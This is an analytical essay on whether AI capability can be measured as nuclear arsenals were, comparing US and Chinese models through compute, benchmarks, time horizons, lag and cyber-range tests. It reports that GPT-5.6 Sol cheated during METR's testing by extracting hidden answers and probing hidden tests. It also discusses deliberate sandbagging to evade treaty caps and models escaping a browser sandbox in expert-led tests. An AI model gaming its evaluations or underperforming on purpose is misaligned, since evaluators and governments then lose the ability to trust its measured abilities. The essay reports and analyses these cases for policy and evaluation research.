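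Higgins and colleagues then questioned some of the judgements in the data, which included France in the 1961 Berlin crisis, when it had no usable nuclear weapons, and Israel in the June 1967 war, when American intelligence believed it had none. They also doubted that anyone could say whether India or Pakistan had the larger arsenal in 1999 and 2001. With their preferred correction and the historical coding unchanged, dropping one crisis, the Angolan war, brought the p-value back below 0.05. A commentary from the Stimson Center objects that the whole debate depends on a few key cases, and that Angola is not one of them.

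Higgins and colleagues did find, across their models, that states with second-strike capability, an assured ability to retaliate, did better in crises. This is consistent with the case for survivable forces, but they warn against drawing strong conclusions from so small a data set, and that warning applies to their own result as well as Kroenig's.

In *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013) studied compellence, the use of threats to make a state do something, such as give up territory, rather than to deter it. In more than 200 such military threats between 1918 and 2001, nuclear states were no more likely to succeed than other states. They argue that nuclear weapons are poor tools for seizing what a state wants, and that using them to punish a refusal would have serious consequences for the state that used them. In later work, they found that a larger arsenal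 did not help a state threatening another nuclear power.

Success rates can mislead if nuclear states make bigger demands. Suppose a nuclear state demands a province and a non-nuclear state demands a border post, and each gets its way half the time. Their success rates are equal, but the nuclear state has gained far more. Sechser and Fuhrmann tried to account for such selection effects. Another difficulty is that few of the threats involved nuclear weapons. H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable XI-15*, a set of reviews of their 2017 book, compares the situation to drivers obeying a traffic officer who has a gun in her holster, though probably not because of the gun.

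In *Compelling with the Bomb?*, Downes and Glaser (2024) therefore looked only for demands backed by an explicit or tacit nuclear threat. They found ten such threats in nine cases since 1945 and put the success rate at 30 per cent. The plausible successes were the American threat to Japan in 1945, the second of two Soviet threats to China in 1969, and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, in which both superpowers got part of what they wanted.

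They think both camps have neglected how states enter crises. A government that expects to lose a nuclear confrontation will usually avoid it or concede early. The governments that remain when the threats turn nuclear are therefore likely to be well matched in strength and determination, and the size of their arsenals will not predict the winner. Japan in 1945 was different because it had not known about the bomb when it chose to fight, so the American monopoly could affect the outcome directly. Downes and Glaser's published article, *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats* (2026), makes the same distinction.

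This weakens the evidence on both sides. If weaker states avoid crises they would lose, superiority could matter a lot without showing up in the record of crises. Still, Downes and Glaser reject the claim that having more weapons helps when both rivals have large, survivable forces. They also cite Kyle Beardsley and Victor Asal, who found that a nuclear monopoly helped states prevail but that the advantage shrank or vanished when both sides had the bomb.

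All these studies examine who won each crisis. None of the crises between nuclear powers ended in nuclear war, so the data cannot show which feature of the arsenals prevented one. The studies are more relevant to whether a stronger state can impose its will. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) reports that some researchers have found that superior strength has no effect, others a limited effect and others a substantial one. It suggests that the researchers disagree partly because nuclear crises do not all work in the same way.

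### Leaders who kept seeking an advantage

Several historians of the arms race say that governments kept worrying about the nuclear balance after they had a secure second strike. If a secure second strike had made the balance irrelevant, they should have stopped. *Nuclear balance and the initiation of nuclear crises* summarises work by Brendan Green, Austin Long, Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, who argue that states constantly tried to cancel out their rivals' advantages and to make their rivals' forces less survivable.

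Green and Long documented how much the United States spent on finding Soviet weapons that were supposed to be hidden. The US Navy listened for Soviet missile submarines with microphones on the seabed and sent its own submarines to follow them. In *The Revolution That Failed* (2020), Green argues that American leaders of the 1970s did not regard mutual vulnerability as settled. They signed treaties based on equal numbers of launchers partly because they expected to do better in accuracy and other technology, which launcher counts did not measure.

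Jervis regarded much of this effort as irrational, and leaders' desire for an advantage does not prove that they could have used one. But deterrence depends on what leaders believe, so their doubts matter even if they were mistaken. Green's evidence counts against the view that submarines had settled the question of survivability by 1970, since in his account each side had to keep working to preserve it. His evidence gives less support to the idea that stability required equal numbers. The American programmes he describes were dangerous because they could find and destroy Soviet forces, and they would have been just as dangerous if the two sides' totals had matched.

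### What parity did

Parity mattered most in domestic politics and diplomacy. After the Jackson amendment, an American president would have struggled to get the Senate to approve a treaty that set a lower ceiling for the United States than for the Soviet Union. The Soviet government wanted recognition as an equal. Equal ceilings gave both governments a treaty they could defend at home, even when their forces were very different. The resulting agreements also helped deterrence indirectly, because they limited some of the weapons that threatened silos and they protected the satellites each side used to watch the other.

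Forces that could survive an attack provided most of the deterrence. The exchange calculation shows that equal numbers alone could not have deterred an attack, and China maintained deterrence for decades without them. Nearly all the scholars in this dispute would accept that a state needs some forces that can survive. They disagree about how secure those forces were and whether an advantage beyond them brought political leverage. Kroenig thinks it did, and neither the 26 confrontations nor the ten nuclear threats provide enough evidence to prove him wrong.

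Nuclear deterrence therefore did not require equal arsenals. Rivals may still need rough equality before they will sign and keep an agreement. If so, the lack of a unit for measuring AI capability would be an obstacle to treaties, but not necessarily to deterrence.

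## What could be counted in AI

American and Chinese AI can be compared on many measures, but the results differ widely. In 2026 China's best models were less than 3 per cent behind on one ranking and 28 per cent behind on another. Other estimates put them four to nine months behind. In 2025 American private investment in AI was 23 times China's. A treaty would need a unit that does well on the four tests drawn from the nuclear agreements: it tracks what matters, the rival can see it, it means the same on both sides and it changes slowly.

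### Chips, power and training compute

Compute is the closest equivalent in AI to a missile launcher. Chips are physical objects, and the data centres used to train frontier models are large buildings that use a lot of electricity and usually take a year or more to construct. A government could count its rival's chips, the electricity its rival's data centres can draw, or the computing operations used to train a particular model.

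The United States has far more AI chips than China, but estimates of the ratio vary. The shares Segal reported for May 2025 give a ratio of five to one, whereas 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts American AI computing power at roughly 16 times China's. The two figures have different dates and may not cover the same machines. A treaty would also need rules for counting chips that differ in speed. Negotiators might count each type as a set number of operations per second, much as START I counted each type of missile as a set number of warheads. They would also have to decide which country's total includes a chip that is in Malaysia but used by a Chinese company. Counting data centres would be simpler but less informative. The United States has 5,427, more than ten times as many as any other country, according to MeriTalk, but a data centre may hold a company's email or a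 hundred thousand AI chips.

Electricity is harder to hide than chips, since a large site needs power lines and cooling. But it is an imprecise guide to compute, because one 100-megawatt site can have twice the compute of another if its chips do twice as many operations for the same power. National electricity totals are a much worse guide. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, points out that industry uses almost two-thirds of China's electricity and that a shortage of advanced chips and memory holds back its AI.

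The number of operations used in training is more closely tied to the finished model, but it is harder to observe and still does not determine how good the model is. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that the American company xAI trained Grok 3 with 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations and that China's Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2 Thinking with 4.2 × 10²⁴, about 83 times fewer. Kimi came out nearly nine months later and scored higher on Epoch's index of capability, 145 to 139. Developers had learned to get more out of each operation in the meantime. Epoch marks its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5 as speculative and has none for many of Anthropic's models, so a rival government would often have to rely on what the developer reported.

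### Scores on a single benchmark

The 2.7 per cent figure comes from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field. The figure compares ratings on Arena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. According to The Next Web (2026), the top American model in March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was rated 1,503, and the top Chinese model, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0-Preview, was rated 1,464. The difference of 39 points is 2.7 per cent of 1,464.

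That percentage means very little, because Arena ratings, like chess ratings, have no natural zero. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would shrink the gap to 1.6 per cent without changing any predicted share of the votes. The 39-point difference is meaningful, because the usual formula for such ratings implies that the leading model wins about 56 per cent of the votes between the two. In May 2023, according to the ratings in Fortune (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4 led China's best model by more than 300 points, which implies winning about 85 per cent. China has therefore closed much of the gap on Arena. But Arena voters choose the answer they like better, and a model can please them without being much use to an army or a laboratory.

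Later results depended heavily on the test. In October, Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 3 per cent on LiveBench, a set of questions and puzzles, where the best American model scored 83.4 and DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) adds that the gap had been 15 per cent earlier in the year and that only three of the top 15 models were Chinese. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state newspaper China Daily, reported a gap of about 3 per cent as the lowest on record. Seven weeks later, Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) reported top scores of 65 for the United States and 47 for China, a gap of 28 per cent, on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis.

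Any single benchmark also becomes saturated over time, meaning that the best models get nearly everything right and it can no longer separate them. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, the top score went from 60 to nearly 100 per cent in a year, as The Decoder reports from the Stanford survey. A saturated benchmark can mislead. In *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), this Chinese model scores 97.8 per cent on a set of school competition mathematics, against 95.0 for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Under a treaty that relied on this test, the two models would have counted as equal, although on PortBench, where a model must rewrite a program in another language, GLM-5.2 scores 41.7 and Mythos Preview 80.1.

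Contamination is a different problem, in which test questions or their answers get into a model's training data, so that a good score partly reflects memory. Developers can also aim at a test without ever seeing its answers. According to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, many companies buy training data for whichever benchmarks they are behind on. When CAISI (2026) examined DeepSeek V4 Pro in April, the model was about two months behind the American frontier on the benchmarks its developer had chosen, but about eight months behind on CAISI's. CAISI's set included PortBench, which it had never published, and a reasoning test that few outsiders had seen. CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, so it had not picked the ones that made DeepSeek look worst.

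Keeping test questions secret prevents contamination but makes the results harder for a rival to trust. If both governments can read the questions, both can train their models for them, and if only one can, the other has to take its word for the result. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, describes the centre as a key part of its efforts to advance American leadership in AI, which would be unlikely to reassure Beijing.

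### Many benchmarks in one score

Combining many benchmarks makes each one's flaws matter less. The usual method comes from school examinations, in which pupils who sit different papers still need comparable grades. CAISI gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model's chance of solving the task is

1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ))

A computer then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. Suppose model A has taken only an easy test and model C only a hard one, and both scored 73 per cent. They can be compared through model B, which took both tests and scored 95 per cent on the easy one and 27 per cent on the hard one. By the formula, B's results put the hard test's difficulty 4 units above the easy one's. Since A and C did equally well on their own tests, C's ability must be 4 units above A's.

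CAISI rescales these units so that 400 points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. It gave DeepSeek V4 Pro 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 per cent of the time. This gap has a definite meaning, unlike a percentage gap on Arena, but it is an average over the kinds of task that CAISI chose.

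The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines 37 benchmarks using a similar method. It uses a model's overall score on each benchmark and also estimates how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Epoch AI set the scale by assigning 130 points to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. Epoch AI reports that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

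The index can compare models that never took the same test, and saturated benchmarks harm it less because harder ones still separate the leaders. But its estimates are rough. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max scored 145.3, with an uncertainty range of 139.8 to 153.2, as wide as eleven months of progress at the frontier. Old scores also change when new results come in. OpenAI's o3 scored 146.8 in one edition and 147.1 in another. A shift of 0.3 does not matter to a researcher, but it could put a model over a treaty limit even though the model had not changed. A change of method, such as the one Artificial Analysis made before Ahmed took his figures from its index, could do the same.

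Testing a model also requires access to it. In July 2026 CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) examined Moonshot's Kimi K3 before its weights were public, but could run only some of their cyber tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) therefore bases the model's overall cyber score on one benchmark of 41 tasks, with an unusually wide margin of error. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent on that benchmark, while the leading American models averaged 76 per cent. An average score can also hide differences in the most serious result, which is running code of the model's own choosing on the target. The American models did this in an average of 20 of the 41 tasks, and Kimi K3 did it in none.

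### Time horizons

METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, measures capability in human working time. It gives a model more than 100 software tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains, and records how often the model succeeds at each. METR then fits a curve in which the chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. If t is the time a person needs for a task, the curve has the form

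1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where b sets how steeply success falls off and h is the time horizon, the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. With b equal to 1, a model with a horizon of one hour would complete 80 per cent of 15-minute tasks and 20 per cent of four-hour tasks. The horizon is not how long the model itself runs, since it may finish a four-hour task in minutes.

Hours of skilled work are easier to grasp than points on an index, but the estimates have wide margins of error. METR put the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range of 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, and the model cheated so often that even the rough size of its horizon was in doubt. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another it used its intermediate submissions to find out about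 the hidden tests.

| How METR treats the cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| By discarding those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

METR does not regard any of these numbers as robust. If a treaty had capped models at 24 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would have complied under METR's usual rule and broken the treaty under the other two. Each government could defend the rule that suited it. A model that steals the answer has not shown that it can do the work, but it has shown some skill at getting past its testers' access restrictions, which would also worry a rival. METR's highest estimate is more than 20 times its lowest, whereas Washington's and Moscow's totals for Soviet delivery vehicles in 1990 differed by less than 4 per cent.

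METR also depended on OpenAI, which gave it access to the model's raw reasoning and had to approve the post before publication. A rival government could not expect the same help.

### Lag in months

Lag is the time a follower needs to reach the leader's current level. Analysts usually estimate it from how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level. Because lag is measured in months, people can compare it across tests with different scales, but the estimate depends on how they treat the jumps between models. Suppose the leader releases a model that scores 140 in January and one that scores 150 in September, and the follower reaches 145 in December. The lag is three months if measured from the leader's first model to score higher than the follower's, and eleven months if measured from the last to score lower. A straight line between the leader's two models passes 145 in May, which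 gives a lag of seven months. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 prefers fitting smooth lines for this reason.

For each day, Epoch takes the best Chinese model and measures how long ago the best American model was last at or below its level. In the example, this method gives the three-month answer. By this measure, China was seven months behind on average between 2023 and the end of 2025. The gap ranged from four months to 14 months, the time Chinese developers took to pass GPT-4. Ahmed reports a more recent Epoch estimate of six to seven months and a possible lag of up to nine.

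Epoch AI's other well-known figure compares open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to run, with closed models, whose developers keep the weights and sell access. Since January 2026, the best open models have been four months behind the best closed ones on average, according to Epoch AI. This is different from the gap between China and the United States, though people easily confuse the two because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open and the leading American ones are closed. There are exceptions in both countries, since Alibaba kept the weights of Qwen3-Max and OpenAI published those of gpt-oss-120b. If China's best developers stopped publishing their weights, open models could fall further behind closed ones without China falling further behind the United States.

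The same data also show how much the definition matters. Epoch puts the average gap between open and closed models at four months, but also at 8 points, which would take about seven months at 14 points a year.

Britain's AISI also compared open and closed models, but only on cyber tasks, and both open models it chose were Chinese. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts them four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with six to ten for the open models of early and mid 2025. On short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched models released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched one released five months earlier. On a simulated attack on a company network, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model released nearly seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than a model seven months older that had not been at the frontier itself. AISI warns against drawing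 conclusions about other abilities.

CAISI's July assessment also found GLM-5.2 level with Claude Opus 4.6 on cyber, a lag of four months. The two institutes' agreement is reassuring, although their governments are close allies. Across all subjects, CAISI found GLM-5.2 level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. Most estimates for 2026 fall between four and nine months, and much of the spread comes from the testers' choice of models and subjects.

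### Investment and national rankings

American private investment in AI reached $285.9 billion in 2025, compared with $12.4 billion in China. CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S* cautions that Chinese state funds complicate the comparison, since private totals leave them out. A dollar also buys more labor in China, where Qian puts laboratory salaries at about an eighth of American ones. Investment is an even less direct measure of capability than chips are, because much of it goes to things that may not pay off for years, or at all.

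National AI rankings combine totals like these with counts of patents, papers and researchers. The Stanford survey reports that China has 74.2 per cent of the world's AI patents and that the United States has far more investment, so whoever sets the weights can largely decide which country comes first. Such rankings may give some indication of a country's prospects over a decade. But, as Qian argues, large national totals of talent, electricity or data are not enough to produce a frontier model.

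### When a score has consequences

Developers currently want high scores because these attract customers and investors. A treaty that capped capability would reverse the incentive. A government could then instruct its laboratories to submit weaker models, or to train a model to fail certain questions on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Leaving out a few lines of instructions can also lower a score. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10 per cent lower on mathematics without a particular prompt from its developer.

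Negotiators could borrow START I's rule for new types of missile and count a model at its best test score with any prompt, tools and amount of computing time. Testers would switch off the model's safeguards, as CAISI does for American models in its capability tests. But while a missile can lift only so much, nobody knows the most a model could do with better prompts and tools. AISI thinks its own tests slightly understate what open models can do.

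Governments would also argue over what a score represents. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) claims that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models, partly by training on their answers. That is one rival's view, and China would still have those capabilities even if it copied them. If the claim is right, it matters more for how quickly China could advance alone than for how strong it is now.

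### What an agreement could use

| Unit | Comparison | Result | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed compute | National totals | US about 16 times China (80,000 Hours) | Tracks ability loosely |
| Training compute | Grok 3 and Kimi K2 Thinking | 83 to 1 (Epoch AI) | Hard to see, tracks ability loosely |
| One benchmark | Best model from each country | Arena 1,503 to 1,464 (The Next Web); LiveBench 83.4 to 81.1 (The Business Times) | Saturates, easy to train for |
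| Combined index | Best model from each country | 65 to 47 (Ahmed) | Changes with its method, open to sandbagging |
| Time horizon | GPT-5.6 Sol alone | 11.3, 71 or over 270 hours (METR) | Depends on the scoring rule and the developer's help |
| Lag | Best Chinese and best American models, 2023–2025 | 7 months on average (Epoch AI) | Depends on the definition |
| Lag | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the US frontier | 8 months (CAISI) | One rival runs the tests |
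| Lag | Two Chinese open models and closed models, cyber only | 4 to 7 months (AISI) | Covers one subject |
| Lag | Open and closed models from any country | 4 months (Epoch AI) | Does not compare countries |
| Private investment | National totals, 2025 | 23 to 1 (CIW) | Omits state money, tracks ability poorly |

Installed compute, measured in chips or data-centre power, is the only one of these units that negotiators could plausibly limit. Inspectors could in principle count it, it takes years to build up, and each government has some control over how much its companies own. Training compute could play a smaller part. For instance, an agreement could require developers to report any training run above a certain size, if both sides had a way to check the reports.

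The other measures are better suited to helping each government estimate its rival's capability. A combined index is the best of them for general ability. Private tests on subjects such as cyber are a useful addition because a government can keep changing the questions without anyone else's agreement. Lag is also useful for these estimates, but it would make a strange treaty limit because a new American model could increase China's lag even if China's own capability stayed the same.

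AI capability therefore has no agreed unit, although states could use compute as a proxy, as they once used launchers. The error in that proxy could be large and hard to estimate, whereas both sides could at least estimate the error in New START's count of bombers. The weaker of two AI models released within nine months of each other was trained with 83 times as much compute as the stronger, and neither government could have worked out the difference in ability by counting chips.

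## Why uneven abilities resist ranking

Even if two rivals agreed on a set of AI tests and trusted the results, they might be unable to say which of them was stronger. One state may lead in some areas and trail in others, so their overall ranking depends on how much weight each area gets. This makes a single score a poor basis for a treaty. It is harder to judge how uneven abilities affect the balance itself. They could make the rivalry safer, since neither state would pull ahead in everything at once, but a lead in one area, most likely cyber attack as of 2026, might be enough to cripple a rival.

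### Jaggedness

An AI model's abilities are uneven, or jagged, if it succeeds less often at one task than at another that people find at least as hard. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* notes that models struggle with some tasks that people do quickly, but easily complete others that people find hard.

Irregular, a company that tests how well AI models can hack, worked with OpenAI to try GPT-6 Astra on 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, which Irregular had sorted by predicted difficulty. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a success rate of 30 per cent on the medium challenges and 39 per cent on the hard ones, though Astra solved none of those rated most difficult. The older GPT-5.6 Sol also did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones. Irregular may have misjudged some of the difficulties, but a rival trying to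 predict what Astra could do would have had the same trouble.

One state is clearly ahead of another in AI only if its models are at least as good in every subject and better in at least one. If each state is better in some subjects, there is no single ranking. Uneven abilities within a single model do not by themselves make two states hard to rank. If American and Chinese models had the same strengths and weaknesses, but the American ones were a little better at everything, the United States would clearly be ahead.

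Profiles are more likely to cross when there are more subjects to compare. Suppose a state has a 90 per cent chance of leading in each subject, independently of the others. Its chance of leading in every subject is 73 per cent if there are three subjects, but only 12 per cent if there are twenty. Real abilities tend to improve together, so this example exaggerates how often profiles cross. The published comparisons of the best American and Chinese models in 2026 show few clear crossings. China's GLM-5.2 beat Claude Mythos Preview on school competition mathematics, but by less than three points on a test where both scored close to the maximum. Ranking the models themselves is therefore more a future problem than a present one. The problem already affects national rankings, which combine models with patents and investment.

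### Who leads depends on the weights

Once profiles cross, any single score needs weights, which set how much each subject counts. The scores below are invented.

| | Cyber operations | Biology | Planning | Average, equal weights | Average, cyber counted twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 90 | 60 | 50 | 66.7 | 72.5 |
| State B | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |

State B leads if all three subjects count equally, and State A leads if cyber counts twice. If biology and planning split the remaining weight equally, A leads whenever cyber has more than about 43 per cent of the total. Negotiators who gave cyber 40 per cent would therefore name a different leader from those who gave it 45. No test could settle which weighting is right, because the choice depends on what each government fears most. Combined indices have the same problem because an index built from ten cyber tests and two biology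 tests gives cyber more weight, even if nobody intended it.

The difficulty of the questions also affects the ranking. Suppose the cyber test has 100 questions, and 50 are so easy that both states' models answer all of them. If the testers drop those 50, A answers 40 of the remaining 50 and B answers 20, so their cyber scores become 80 and 40. With equal weights, A now leads by 63.3 to 60, although neither the states' AI nor the weights have changed.

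Each rival would have a reason to push for particular weights. If the scores were only for prestige, A would want cyber to count heavily. If a treaty capped the total score, A would want cyber to count for little so that it could keep more of its cyber capability, and B would want the opposite. American critics of the early nuclear agreements wanted the treaties to count throw-weight, in which the Soviet Union led, for a similar reason.

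The rivals could avoid weighting abilities against one another by limiting each one separately. SALT II could limit MIRVed missiles on land because a silo cannot quickly be converted to another use, whereas one AI model has many uses. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, point out that a single model could draft legal documents, write scam emails and assist with protein design on the same day, and an inspector would see no difference. (By their own account, an AI model largely wrote that part of the article.) They conclude that counting and capping does not suit AI, and that the United States should instead deny China advanced chips and the tools to make them. Their example rules out counting a model as one kind of weapon, but testers can still measure each of its abilities, as AISI does with cyber.

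### Why uneven progress might be calming

A balance does not need a single ranking, however, and the lack of one might even help. Mazarr made this case in February 2026 in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for RAND. Superintelligence here means AI that can do thousands of things as well as people, and in some cases far better. Mazarr was answering Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who expect rival states to sabotage any project that might give one of them a monopoly on superintelligence. They warned that such a state might overwhelm others as the conquistadors overwhelmed the Aztecs.

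Mazarr doubts that such a moment will come. He expects superintelligence to emerge through a thousand small steps, probably over a longer period than some forecasters suggest, so that no single step gives a state the chance to dominate. He also expects it to arrive in some subjects well before others. He thinks greater intelligence won't bring proportionate gains in biology, scientific discovery and strategic decisions, because cause and effect are too tangled and chance is too important. Developers will probably also need methods beyond today's language models, and a variety of methods should make progress even more uneven.

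Mazarr accepts that what governments believe matters at least as much as the facts. If either government expected a sudden and complete advantage, it might attack the other's AI industry first. But American officials assume they are ahead and can stay there, and most accounts of Chinese official thinking describe a gradual competition in which using AI matters as much as having the best model. Mazarr therefore worries less about one state suddenly dominating the other than about a series of smaller dangers, such as terrorists making a pathogen or AI systems causing harm on their own. He proposes a strategy that relies on restraint and resilience.

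His argument requires progress to be both gradual and uneven. If progress were gradual but general, one state would slowly fall behind in everything. If it were uneven but sudden, a state could leap ahead in one dangerous ability. Two states with different strengths also may not find the difference reassuring. If A could disable B's networks and B could do A equal harm by other means, each might want to use its advantage before the other did, like Schelling's gunfighters.

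Mazarr concedes that his conclusion could change if "a single, profound threshold" forced one or both sides to face the possibility of strategic defeat. The argument therefore depends on whether one ability could be such a threshold.

### When one ability could be enough

An average is a good guide to safety only if strength in one subject makes up for weakness in another. Suppose State B's military networks can keep out any attacker whose cyber score is below 85. State A, with a score of 90, gets in even though B has the higher equally weighted average, and B's lead in biology doesn't help stop the attack. A's progress from 60 to 84 would not have affected B's security, but one more point would have let A in.

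Another reason gradual progress can have sudden effects is that a large cyber attack is a chain of steps, all of which have to work. If each of 32 steps succeeds independently with probability p, the whole chain succeeds with probability p³².

| Chance of success at each step | Chance of completing all 32 |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 98% | 52% |
| 99% | 72% |

Real attackers can retry a failed step or go around it, so they would do better than the table suggests. But the table shows how an attacker that improves by a few percentage points at each step can go from almost always failing to usually succeeding. Mazarr expects both AI abilities and their consequences to grow gradually, but gradual gains in ability could still have sudden consequences.

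### A 32-step attack

AISI has tested AI models on an attack with exactly that many steps. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's model, announced in April 2026, succeeded at 73 per cent of expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. Such exercises test one skill at a time. For a more realistic test, AISI built "The Last Ones", a cyber range (a simulated network for practising attacks) with about 20 machines on four connected networks. The attacker starts with access to the network, explores it and tries to take it over completely, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

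Each model had ten attempts and could process up to 100 million tokens, the short pieces of text that language models read and write, in each attempt. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 later completed it too, and a newer version of Mythos Preview did better than the original. UK AISI and CAISI ran the same test on China's Kimi K3 in July. The last column below gives the range of true success rates consistent with each result, at 95 per cent confidence.

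| Model | Complete attacks in 10 attempts | Consistent with a true rate of |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0–31% |
| Kimi K3 | 1 | 0–45% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 | 7–65% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 | 7–65% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 | 26–88% |

Ten attempts are too few to show that the newer Mythos Preview was better at this than GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) mentions that sceptics made a similar point about other cyber benchmarks, on which GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview. If they were right, Anthropic's lead in this ability was brief, even over another American company.

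The average number of steps separates the countries more clearly. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and GLM-5.2 reached step 11, while the strongest American models reached 28.5. But Kimi K3 did complete the attack once, about three months after AISI reported that the first American model had done so. A government worried about average skill would therefore see a large American lead, while one worried about whether its rival could complete the attack at all would see that both countries now had a model that could.

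Results also depend on the compute budget. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI's paper on seven earlier models, found that performance rose with the logarithm of the compute used during the attack, with no sign of levelling off. Each tenfold increase in compute added about the same amount of progress, so a state with more chips could get further with the same model.

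The Last Ones was an easy target in several ways. It had no human defenders and no defensive software, the attacker faced no penalty for setting off alarms, and AISI had deliberately left a route through the network. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access, but AISI could not say for sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

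### Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI judged that GPT-6 Astra had become the first of its models to cross its highest threshold for cyber capability, which it calls Critical. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model meets this threshold if it can either find and exploit zero-days (flaws that defenders do not yet know about) in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

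OpenAI's evidence included Astra's perfect score on the 41-task benchmark that CAISI and AISI had used for Kimi K3. Concerned about contamination, OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws that had become known more recently. Astra did much better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two zero-days in the process. In tests led by human experts, it also escaped a browser's sandbox and ran commands on the host computer. OpenAI set the threshold, ran much of the testing and made the judgement itself. A company may like the attention such a label brings, although OpenAI also delayed parts of Astra's development and restricted access to the model's cyber abilities.

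Irregular's results were more mixed. Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and found zero-days in a widely used database and a mobile device. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened (especially well-protected) target. OpenAI also describes the browser and operating system in its own tests as hardened, so the two companies may mean different levels of protection. Astra's performance also varied across cyber tasks. It succeeded every time at Irregular's short network attacks but only 52 per cent of the time at evasion, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol.

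AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a later test on a harder range, a network with stronger security than The Last Ones and no route deliberately built through it. With their cyber safeguards switched off, both Astra models took over the network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI had spent five months building the range and that GPT-6.2 Astra needed just over five hours to take it over.

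GPT-5.6 Sol had already averaged 94 per cent on Irregular's short network attacks, against Astra's 100. This small gain on single tasks went with a change from failing every attempt on a whole network to succeeding on every attempt. The tests are different, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it fits the way success rates multiply across the steps of a long attack. It is some evidence against Mazarr's view that gradual progress gives rivals time to adjust.

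### From a company network to a rival state

Zero Energy simulated a fictional company with valuable research, and no human team defended it. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the result did not prove AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* (2026), he added that the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones. AISI regards the result as a conservative estimate of what the models can do.

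There is less evidence from real attacks. Dodge and Hochberg recount that in November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude Code tool to carry out 80 to 90 per cent of a spying campaign. The group targeted about 30 organisations and broke into roughly four. Because the attackers used an American model, ranking the best American and Chinese models would have given a wrong estimate of what China could do.

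The ranges also test only the ability to attack. The same models can find flaws for defenders to fix, and Anthropic launched a programme worth more than $100 million alongside Mythos Preview to secure important software. A state with the best model might therefore become harder to attack as well as better at attacking. A rival with a model nearly as good could also find flaws in its own systems.

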